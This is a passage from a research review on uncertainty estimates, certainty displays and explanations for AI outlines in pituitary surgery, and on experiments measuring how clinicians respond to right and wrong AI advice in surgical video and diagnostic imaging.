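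These are good reasons to prefer one display to another, but surgeons' satisfaction with a display doesn't show that it helps them check the AI, because nobody in the survey had to decide whether to follow an outline. The certainty score came first for showing how accurate the AI is, but the researchers had made the number up. One surgeon called the certainty map the most useful display for surgery because it showed low certainty at the inner border of the carotid. The researchers had chosen that colouring, and a real model might show high certainty at the same border.

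Khan and colleagues acknowledge that people can be satisfied with an explanation they only partly understand, and that preferences may differ in live surgery. Testing how explanations affect behaviour requires an experiment like *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, in which an interface with certainty labels lowered trust in the worst outlines but did not significantly improve performance.

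### What "75% certain" means

One respondent asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to anchor on the other numbers in view. A score of 80% might seem fine beside scores in the 60s but unacceptable beside scores in the 90s. Khan and colleagues suggest that surgeons could guard against anchoring by making their own judgement before switching on the overlay.

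No one can answer the first surgeon's question yet, because 75% is the average probability of the pixels inside the outline, not the chance that the edge is in a safe place. To set a threshold, researchers would have to collect many outlines that scored about 75% and measure how often the edge was dangerously wrong.

Even then, a threshold that works on average might fail in a particular patient. Jungo and Reyes (2019), in *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation*, studied this in diagnostic imaging, using MRI scans of brain tumours and photographs of skin lesions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. The models they tested were nearly well calibrated over each whole set of images, but only because overconfidence for some patients cancelled out underconfidence for others.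 On the brain scans, the models were overconfident for about 32% of patients and underconfident for about 28%. On the skin images, the figures were 18% and 46%.

Jungo and Reyes conclude that combining pixel certainties into one figure per patient is not reliable enough to detect failed outlines. Khan and colleagues cite their paper when describing the certainty score to be shown to surgeons. The structures in both collections were large, and Jungo and Reyes caution that results may differ for very small ones. A score for the carotid could therefore do better or worse.

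### Ambiguous scenes and unfamiliar scenes

An AI outline can be uncertain because the scene is ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. If smooth bone runs from the sella to the carotid without a visible ridge, experts will put the edge in different places, and more training images won't resolve the ambiguity. An outline can also be uncertain because the scene is unfamiliar to the model. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training images of similar scenes would help. Unfamiliar scenes are common in this operation. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery*, a review, reports that the models are highly sensitive to differences between hospitals in cameras, colour settings, bleeding, dirty lenses and surgical style.

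A certainty score from a single pass of the model mainly reflects ambiguity. The model's internal settings are fixed after training, and softmax always divides the full 100% among the labels it was trained on, leaving nothing for scenes unlike the training data. So the model can give a wrong label a probability of 99% when a scene is unfamiliar.

Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated the problem with networks trained to read handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The networks reliably gave high uncertainty for the ambiguous digits, but for unfamiliar pictures of clothing, the uncertainty could take any value. Two networks trained on the same data could give the same clothing picture completely different uncertainties.

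Khan and colleagues accept this limit for the score used in operations, which they say indicates how ambiguous a scene is, not how familiar. That may be slightly too strict. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that single-pass confidence separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones with a score of 75% to 99%, where guessing would give 50%. Methods designed for the purpose typically add only one to five percentage points. Deep networks tend to respond weakly to images that lack the features they were trained to find, and a weak response lowers confidence. But these results come from standard collections of everyday images, and single-pass confidence fails when the network represents unfamiliar images much like familiar ones. This might well happen with a bloodstained sella seen through another hospital's camera.

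In robotic surgery, a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its outline is right. Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, used video of robotic operations in which a model outlined the instruments. They degraded the images with blur, noise, compression and changes in brightness or contrast, producing 24,750 test frames. They counted an outline as failed if the area it shared with the correct outline was less than 75% of the area the two covered together. When they compared a failed outline with one that passed, the model's own uncertainty was higher for the failed one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

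A separate monitoring program that also used the outline's shape, its movement between frames and the quality of the image reached 95%. However, at moderate degradation and with a single alarm threshold, it flagged 40% of the correct outlines, and a surgeon who sees that many false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms. The test frames also came from only three video sequences.

The result reversed with a different outlining model, where uncertainty alone picked out the failed outline 99% of the time, compared with 93% for the monitor. Some models are evidently much more prone to confident mistakes than others, so a certainty display that works with one model may be useless with another.

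### What ensembles and Bayesian methods add and cost

To detect unfamiliar scenes more directly, developers can train several networks separately and compare their outputs, a method called an ensemble. If two networks each give a pixel a 50% probability of being carotid, both outputs indicate that the scene is ambiguous. If one instead gives 99% and the other 1%, a surgeon with only the first network would see 99% and miss the disagreement. The average is still 50%, but the gap between the outputs suggests that the training data did not determine how to treat such a scene.

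The calculation separates these cases by subtraction:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

With entropy in bits, the first pair gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gives 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Disagreement therefore measures unfamiliarity, and the average entropy that remains measures ambiguity.

Bayesian methods use a range of plausible internal settings instead of a single fixed set. Computing that range exactly is impractical for large networks, so developers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the same network several times and switches off a random selection of its parts each time. This avoids having to train several networks, according to *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025).

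Both methods can detect unfamiliar medical images. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), a study of diagnostic imaging, uncertainty rose as the outlines became less accurate on unfamiliar scans. The study's most elaborate method combined five networks with three dropout passes each, or 15 passes per image. However, the gain over a single pass can be small. Jungo and Reyes tested dropout with 20 passes and an ensemble of ten networks, and found that the ensemble was the most reliable overall but no method clearly stood out. Networks trained on similar images can also make the same mistake and agree on a wrong edge.

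Repeated passes multiply the computing work. Khan and colleagues say this currently limits the use of such methods during surgery, though not for reviewing recordings afterwards. At 24 frames a second, the software has about 42 milliseconds for each frame, which may be enough for a fast model. The accelerated model in *PitSurgRT* can process 298 frames a second, so in theory it could make ten passes per frame and still handle almost 30 frames a second. Larger models would manage fewer passes in the same time.

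An alternative that needs less computation is to measure an image's similarity to the training data during a single pass. On one benchmark of everyday images, Mukhoti and colleagues' version of this method scored 97.9% at recognising unfamiliar pictures, compared with 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks and 94.4% for ordinary single-pass uncertainty.

This is a reason not to dismiss the scene similarity score, even though surgeons liked it less than the certainty displays. Khan and colleagues suggest that it may be partly redundant, because some certainty estimates also reveal unfamiliar scenes. But the certainty score they used in operations, which comes from a single pass, is not one of those estimates. Developers could meet the surgeons' objections by hiding the similarity score and using it to withhold the certainty percentage when the scene is too unlike the training images. The survey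 did not include such a display.

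## A randomised trial of certainty labels in pituitary surgery

A randomised trial published in 2026 used video of pituitary operations to test whether certainty labels and background information change how clinicians respond to AI outlines of varying quality. Two experiments from 2024 tested whether AI helps people read surgical images, but their results conflict on who benefits. None of the three studies involved a surgical robot.

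### Who gained from AI help in 2024

In a 2024 study, Khan and colleagues asked 24 people at a London hospital to outline the sella on six still images. They then laid the AI's outline over each drawing, without a certainty score or reasons, and let participants keep or change their own.

| Group (six people each) | Dice score alone | Dice score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 0.662 | 0.789 |
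| Junior trainees | 0.721 | 0.801 |
| Intermediate trainees | 0.716 | 0.763 |
| Experts | 0.734 | 0.745 |

Students improved the most and ended up outperforming the experts, who left most of their drawings unchanged. Khan and colleagues, who did not measure trust, suggest that the experts either had little to gain or did not trust the AI.

Some of the improvement may not be due to the AI's advice. Participants redrew each image soon after their first attempt, and no comparison group made a second attempt without the AI. The same team of annotators also drew both the outlines used as correct answers and those used to train the model, so participants who moved towards the model's line were also moving towards those annotators' habits.

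Some drawings got worse after people saw the AI's outline. Scores fell on 22.2% of the images for students and 16.7% for experts, or about 27 of the 144 drawings across all four groups. This count is approximate because the paper gives 76 altered drawings, but its percentages imply that about 100 scores changed. Some of the 27 may reflect over-reliance, but a drawing can also get worse because someone redraws it carelessly. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the new edge had moved towards the AI's.

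The Dice score itself also hides something important for safety. It is calculated as

Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (area of one outline + area of the other)

Suppose the true sella covers 1,000 pixels. A surgeon who outlines all of it plus 100 pixels of carotid artery, a dangerous error, scores 2,000 ÷ 2,100, or 0.952. A surgeon who stays inside the sella but leaves out 100 pixels scores slightly lower, at 1,800 ÷ 1,900, or 0.947.

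Khan and colleagues therefore also measured the area that participants wrongly marked as sella. With AI, this error fell from 24.6% to 19.8% on average, but for experts it fell only slightly, from 24.0% to 23.2%.

Williams, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Surgical Scene Recognition*, found that the most experienced surgeons gained the most. Participants judged whether each of 15 still frames from open brain operations showed an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. In September 2022, 230 neurosurgeons, anaesthetists and nurses did this without help. In June 2023, 118 people did it with the AI's answer and a heat map, and were told that the model had been 81% accurate in earlier tests. Accuracy was 70% without AI and 78% with it. Among attending neurosurgeons, who have finished their training, it was 77% without AI and 92% with it.

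The model missed the aneurysm in two of the seven frames that contained one, and got everything else right. The 12 attendings with AI help therefore saw 24 wrong suggestions between them. According to the published counts, they made five mistakes in total on the aneurysm frames, so they must have rejected at least 19 of the 24. That puts *r*, the share of wrong suggestions rejected, at 79% or more. By the same reasoning, they accepted at least 91% of the right suggestions.

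Nurses were more accurate with AI than without it on frames without an aneurysm (69% against 57%), where the model made no errors. On frames with an aneurysm, where the AI could mislead them, they were slightly less accurate with it (72% against 74%).

Everyone who had AI help saw both the answer and the heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the heat maps contributed to the attendings' performance. For one of the two missed aneurysms, the heat map put little weight on the aneurysm's white dome, which was in plain view, and a surgeon could have taken that as a reason to reject the answer. But 85% of neurosurgeons recognised that aneurysm, so the attendings may not have needed the map. The researchers also didn't randomise people to the two rounds, and the group of 12 attendings was small.

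### An explanation for the difference

Williams and Khan, who led the two studies, and their colleagues compared such results in a commentary, *A surgical approach to building impactful artificial intelligence* (2025). They argue that differences in trust and transparency critically shaped the AI's impact. The results partly fit this explanation. Khan's experts saw only an outline and mostly ignored it, whereas Williams's attendings had a heat map and an accuracy figure and seem to have used the AI well.

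However, neither experiment measured trust, and the tasks were very different. Changing a yes to a no takes one click, while redrawing an outline takes more effort, which an expert may not think worthwhile for a small correction. Khan's participants also served as their own comparison, whereas Williams compared two groups nine months apart. Any of these differences could have produced the opposite patterns. To test the role of transparency, researchers need to keep the task and the AI the same and change only what surgeons learn about the AI.

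### How the 2026 trial worked

*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a preprint that Hudson, Khan and colleagues posted in June 2026, describes a trial of two AI systems that outlined the sella on video from real operations. The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery, half to a basic system and half to an enhanced one. The enhanced system came with an explanation of the model, information about earlier publications and certainty labels showing how reliable each outline was.

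Participants worked online through six video clips. On each clip, they first outlined the sella without help, then again with the option of using the AI. After each drawing, they rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers scored the drawings by their Dice overlap with the correct outline. They ordered the clips so that the AI's performance got steadily worse, except on the final clip. Sixty-four people finished, 31 with the basic system and 33 with the enhanced one.

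| Clip | Median trust, basic | Median trust, enhanced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at its best | 5.00 | 5.00 | .521 |
| AI at its worst | 3.67 | 3.00 | .035 |
| Final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 | .019 |

The enhanced group trusted the worst outline less than the other group did, while trust in the best outline did not differ detectably between the groups. This is roughly what good trust calibration would look like, and it counts against the fear that extra information simply makes an AI more persuasive.

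The test statistics give a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other, here 31 × 33 = 1,023 pairs. Counting ties as half, the user of the basic system reported more trust in about 65% of pairs on the worst clip and 67% on the final clip. No difference would give 50%. The enhanced system therefore made a moderate difference, but many of its users still trusted the worst outline more than many basic users did.

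Median trust also fell in the basic group, by 1.33 points between the best and worst clips, compared with 2.00 points in the enhanced group. Most of the adjustment therefore happened without labels or background information, presumably because experienced clinicians could see that the outlines were poor. Labels might help more with anatomy that clinicians can't judge by eye, such as a carotid artery under bone, because clinicians have less other information there. But the labels might also be less reliable, since the model performs poorly on the same anatomy.

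### Similar accuracy, less variation

The AI improved participants' outlines overall, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on either the best or the worst clip. A trial with about 32 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. This trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

Another possible reason for the lack of a difference on the worst clip is that most basic users had already rejected the bad outline, so the labels had few mistakes left to prevent. Average scores can't distinguish this from many people in both groups following the bad outline.

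For the best AI outline, senior clinicians had a median score of 0.95 with the enhanced system and 0.90 with the basic one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .066). If it is real, the additions helped experts accept good advice, as the 2025 commentary would predict.

The clearest difference in performance was that scores varied less in the enhanced group when the AI was inaccurate. The interquartile range, the width of the band containing the middle half of the scores, was 0.07 for the enhanced group and 0.21 for the basic group (p = .004). This may matter more for safety than the medians do, because a surgeon at the lower end of the wider band could be the one who injures an artery.

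But scores can be consistently poor, for example if everyone copies the same bad outline. The enhanced group's lower trust makes this less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. It would help to know whether the lowest scores rose. It would also help to know whether the enhanced group's scores already varied less when its members drew alone, since randomisation can leave such a difference between groups this small.

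The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The researchers ran at least seven tests, covering trust on three clips, performance on two, the seniors' performance and the spread. A strict correction would divide the usual threshold of .05 by seven, giving about .007, and only the difference in spread would pass. The two differences in trust are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they come from the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

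### Did the labels cause the difference?

The enhanced group received the labels, the explanation of the model and the publications together, so the trial can't show what the labels would do alone. In their October 2026 report on the preference survey, Khan and colleagues cite the trial to suggest that adding certainty estimates "may improve trust calibration". The trial supports that claim only for all three combined.

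The results give some reason to credit the labels rather than the background information. The groups' trust differed on the worst clip but not on the best. The labels could change with the outline, but the background information was the same for every clip, so if it simply made people more or less trusting, it should have changed their trust in the best outline too. However, an explanation of the model could have taught people what its failures look like, and they would then have lost trust in the bad outlines even without labels.

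An experiment outside surgery shows that information about an AI's certainty can lower trust. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024), some participants received support to help them notice when the AI's stated confidence did not match its accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, these participants rated their trust in its predictions at 4.4 on average, compared with 5.2 for those without the support. Their trust in the AI's overall capability also fell from 5.2 to 4.2. If the background information in the pituitary trial had a similar effect, it could explain part of the difference in trust.

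Certainty displays do not always lower trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a study of diagnostic imaging, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines on MRI scans. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average trust was 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, and they took 39 seconds per review instead of 45. Higher trust and faster review are good if the outlines are right, but the results could be the same if the physicians had stopped checking. The pituitary trial is more informative because it compares trust in good and bad outlines.

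Trust ratings don't show whether participants followed the outlines. In the first-in-human study, published four months after the preprint, Khan and colleagues list the effect of certainty scores on trust and reliance as a question for later trials.

### The puzzle of the final clip

Over the first five clips, the AI's outlines got worse as participants gained experience with the system, which makes the effects of quality and experience hard to separate. The enhanced group might have trusted the worst outline less because its label showed low certainty, or because seeing labels on several clips had made the group warier in general. Only the final clip, which broke the order, could help to separate these explanations.

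Its outline must have been better than the worst one, but the interpretation depends on how much better. If it was nearly as good as the best outline, both groups trusted it too little. The enhanced group's median of 3.67 was then 1.33 points below what the same group had given an outline of similar quality, and the basic group's shortfall was half as large. The labels, or the information that came with them, would have deepened a distrust that lasted after the AI's outlines had improved. If participants also rejected the outline, this would be under-reliance.

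If the final outline was mediocre, a rating of 3.67 may have been about right, and the basic group may have been too trusting.

The ratings fit either account. Median trust rose by about 0.67 points in both groups between the worst clip and the final one, although a high certainty label on a good outline should have restored trust faster in the enhanced group. Perhaps the final outline was not very good, its label was low, or participants who had just seen several poor outlines no longer believed a high label. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing the outline's Dice score and label with the participants' drawings before and after they saw it. Without that comparison, the trial is better evidence that the enhanced system lowered trust in bad outlines than that it kept trust in good ones.

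### What a follow-up must measure

The most direct measure of over-reliance is how often surgeons who judge correctly alone move towards a wrong AI outline. The trial is well suited to measuring this because participants drew each outline twice, first without access to the AI and then with it.

Suppose a surgeon first places the inner edge of the sella correctly, and the AI places it two millimetres too close to the carotid. If the surgeon's second edge is 1.5 millimetres closer to the artery than the first, the surgeon has moved three quarters of the way to the AI's edge. Researchers could calculate this share for every participant and every stretch of the outline near an artery. Unlike the Dice score, it would show whether people moved in the dangerous direction. It would also separate surgeons who followed the AI from those whose second attempt was worse for another reason.

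The same calculation can reveal under-reliance if the researchers count how often surgeons who were wrong on their own failed to move towards a correct AI outline. A useful label should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Few studies have measured this directly, in pituitary surgery or elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions*, a review of AI for diagnosing growths beneath the lining of the gut, covers no study designed to test whether wrong AI advice can make a doctor change a correct reading.

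A follow-up would also need many more bad outlines. Suppose surgeons without labels switch from a correct judgement to a wrong outline 40% of the time, and labels cut this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 80 cases in each group where a surgeon who was right alone then sees a bad outline. If surgeons are right alone 70% of the time, 33 people who each see one bad outline would provide only 23 such cases. Five bad outlines each would provide about 115. The trial would probably need the cases beyond 80, because the same surgeon tends to behave similarly from one clip to the next.

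Researchers could isolate the effect of the labels by assigning people to four groups: labels only, background information only, both, or neither. They could also show each participant the clips in a different random order, so that good outlines sometimes come before bad ones and sometimes after. Some of the bad outlines should carry high certainty labels, because real models can assign high certainty to wrong answers. Labels that help surgeons reject doubtful outlines might also lead them to accept these bad ones, and a trial that gave every bad outline a low certainty label would miss that harm.

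## What heat maps and written reasons do when the advice is wrong

Most of the evidence on explanations and wrong advice comes from doctors reading images at a desk. Experiments with surgical video have so far used only a few bad outlines. Researchers in diagnostic imaging can use many more wrong answers, because attaching one to a stored scan endangers nobody. They usually know the right answer from a biopsy or a panel of experts, and dozens of doctors can read the same scan. An ethics committee is unlikely to let anyone deliberately misplace an outline during an operation, and no second surgeon could repeat the same operation for comparison.

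### How strongly wrong advice affects radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which guides the patient's further care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

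Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the suggestion was wrong, though accuracy fell least among the most experienced. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

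It is hard to tell how large the drop would be in a hospital. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the answers had no consequences. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 without one.

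The experiment did not test explanations, but it is not a pure baseline for advice without them either. Its interface included a heat map that readers could switch off, according to the captions in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

AI can also mislead radiologists when it misses something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. They looked at those cases less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Explanations are poorly suited to this kind of error because they usually accompany something the AI has flagged. If it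 flags nothing, there may be no heat map or written reason to check.

### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, tested 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, on reading scans rather than operating. Each surgeon looked at up to 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw a heat map, and could change their answer after each step. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

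The neurosurgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's answer. Adding the heat map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Because there were only two possible answers, the published counts also show how often the neurosurgeons were correct when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| | Alone | With AI's answer | With answer and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
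| AI right (670 decisions) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

Seeing the AI's answer improved the neurosurgeons' decisions when it was right, as it usually was, and worsened them when it was wrong. They changed 44 decisions after seeing the answer, always to agree with the AI, and 36 of those changes were correct. They still used judgment, switching 38% of the time when the AI was right and they had been wrong, but only 16% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right.

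The heat map then changed only 13 of 759 decisions. Where the AI was wrong, three decisions moved away from its mistake and two moved towards it, so the heat map didn't expose the errors or make them noticeably more convincing.

This is limited evidence on wrong advice, because all 89 decisions concern the same three scans, and Jin and colleagues question the recorded diagnosis for one of them. They also acknowledge that people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their answer again. A heat map shown with the advice, as it would be on a surgical display, could have a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful.

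Jin and colleagues compared 16 heat-map methods and chose the one that best reflected what drove the model's output, so an unfaithful heat map is unlikely to explain the result. The neurosurgeons complained that the heat map marked places without identifying what was there. One wondered whether a highlighted patch meant dead tissue, but a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere was not highlighted. Another wanted to know why areas outside the tumour were highlighted.

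How sensible a heat map looked was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The neurosurgeons rated each map from 0 to 10 for how well it matched their own judgement. In the published examples, the map for one correct answer averaged 3.13, while the map for one wrong answer averaged 4.13.

Twenty-three of the 35 participants asked for a heat map on fewer than 30% of the scans, and they were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the AI. That is a sensible use of limited time, but a doctor who has made the same mistake as the AI is less likely to look. In 39 of the 89 decisions where the AI was wrong, the neurosurgeon had independently given the same wrong answer.

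### Heat maps that point to the wrong place

Fok and Weld accepted that an explanation can expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung model that highlights something outside the lung. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested almost exactly this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the histories, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

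Some of the AI advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so the error was visible. Half of the participants saw heat maps with the advice.

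| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, so the heat maps may have helped a little. These figures make it hard to argue that the heat maps made the bad advice much more persuasive.

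Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what heat maps are meant to convey and what the one in front of them shows. Someone who doesn't know that the colours mark the evidence for pneumonia has no reason to worry about a highlighted collarbone. Many surgeons would probably need training in both before they acted on a heat map that was brightest over a pool of blood.

### A study in which heat maps helped

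*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more favourable result. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases at least a month apart: alone, with an AI's suggested category, and with the category and a heat map. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible. The radiologists saw the suggestion before judging half of the shifted cases, and judged the other half first, with the chance to revise afterwards.

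AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the share of cases in which they went along with the wrong suggestion:

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Radiologist first | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The least experienced readers improved the most when they saw the suggestion first, with the share of wrong suggestions they followed falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced still followed about one wrong suggestion in six. Readers did not appear to reject more good advice. On the mammograms with unaltered suggestions, they were 90.1% accurate with the AI and heat map, compared with 86.2% alone.

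The raw figures, which show over-reliance falling from 36.1% to 17.8% with heat maps, probably exaggerate the effect. In the researchers' adjusted analysis, heat maps cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by 44% when the suggestion came first. Applied to the starting rate of 36.1%, that gives a rate of about 24%.

The order of the phases is a bigger problem. Before the radiologists saw heat maps, they had read the same mammograms twice and worked with an AI that was wrong on nearly a third of them, so they may simply have become warier.

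The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. They altered the suggested category, but the heat map came from the model. If they left the map unchanged, it supported the model's original answer, and a radiologist might have noticed the mismatch. When a model makes a real mistake, the wrong answer and the heat map come from the same calculation, so they are more likely to agree.

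In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns trainees that a heat map can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing, and he wants them to treat it as a prompt to look again. That may be what happened in his study, since a second look at a mammogram can reveal an error even if the heat map explains nothing.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies and found only six that explicitly tested whether explanations protect doctors from wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found a benefit used designs meant to make doctors deliberate, rather than ordinary heat maps. Explanations did far better on softer measures such as trust, which they increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it.

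The same review describes an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. The researchers made these explanations by hand, so a model's explanations may differ. The experiment is still stronger evidence than the mammography study, because it had 15 times as many readers and avoided that study's problem of order by comparing separate groups of people.

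### Written reasons

Language models can now explain advice in fluent sentences, and doctors like these explanations. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether this preference is justified. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 under each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a heat map, with a written reason, or with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The model that wrote the reasons was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so its writing resembled a radiologist's.

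Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants given only written reasons were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given only heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. The written reasons made participants more inclined to agree with the advice.

The participants did not notice this. They ranked the system with written reasons highest on average and the one with heat maps lowest. They also guessed that the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although both gave equally accurate advice. This is some of the best clinical evidence for the competence-signal argument, and it implies that the argument applies more to fluent text than to heat maps.

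Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and participants tended to accept the suggestion; the radiologists had rated its explanations highly. In another, the AI wrongly suggested collapsed lung tissue, but its poor explanations helped participants spot the mistake.

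Explanations helped when good ones accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both a written reason and a heat map than with advice alone, and 7.1 points more accurate than with the written reason alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Wrong advice was especially misleading when it came with a relatively accurate written reason. Participants were about 10 points more likely to accept it than when it came with no explanation.

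The model's explanations were usually less accurate when its advice was wrong. Developers can't simply build in this match, because they would need to know when the advice is wrong. A better language model could weaken the link by describing the anatomy correctly even when the outline is wrong. The surgeon would then lose an inaccurate description that might have revealed the error.

Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong switched to a correct answer 77% of the time when the model's answer came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. But physicians who had been right switched to a wrong answer 65% of the time with a supporting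 citation, compared with 8% without one. Three physicians judged which citations counted as supporting, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The questions did not involve surgery.

Expertise offers some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among lay people. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. It's less clear that AI training offers similar protection. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training. Those given advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The training may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

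### The same explanation affects doctors differently

Most of these results are averages, which can hide large changes in individuals. In a 2025 Oxford study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first without help, then with a model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of training images, much like the nearest neighbours display in the pituitary survey.

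Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second improvement was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants could have done better by copying its estimate every time.

On average, participants agreed with the model on 70% of images without explanations and 73% with them. But one person's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two others agreed with the model every time in both stages. With 65 images per stage, changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the change may have come from practice because the explanations always came last.

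Nicolson and colleagues tried to predict who would benefit from explanations. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict this. The only good indicator was whether participants said afterwards that the explanations were helpful, since those who did had usually improved. Explanations also made participants slightly more confident in their estimates but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model.

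The experiment had only ten participants. Sonographers also normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so the participants may have been unusually open to advice. Still, a hospital that gives its surgeons explanations can't assume that they will all respond like the average. If one surgeon in ten starts accepting nearly every outline, the department's overall figures may hardly change.

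### How surgery differs from reading images

The clearest difference between these experiments and surgery is time. In Kayser's experiment, people took 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 with a written one. Nicolson's participants took 17 to 20 seconds per image. A surgeon who is moving instruments can't spend seven extra seconds reading every time the view changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links over-reliance in some studies to time pressure and to explanations that users found highly reassuring. So time pressure probably strengthens automation bias in surgery, particularly during bleeding. Time pressure matters less before a planned step such as opening the bone over the carotid, when the surgeon can usually stop and look.

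An overlay is also harder to ignore than a label beside an X-ray, which a radiologist can leave until after studying the picture.

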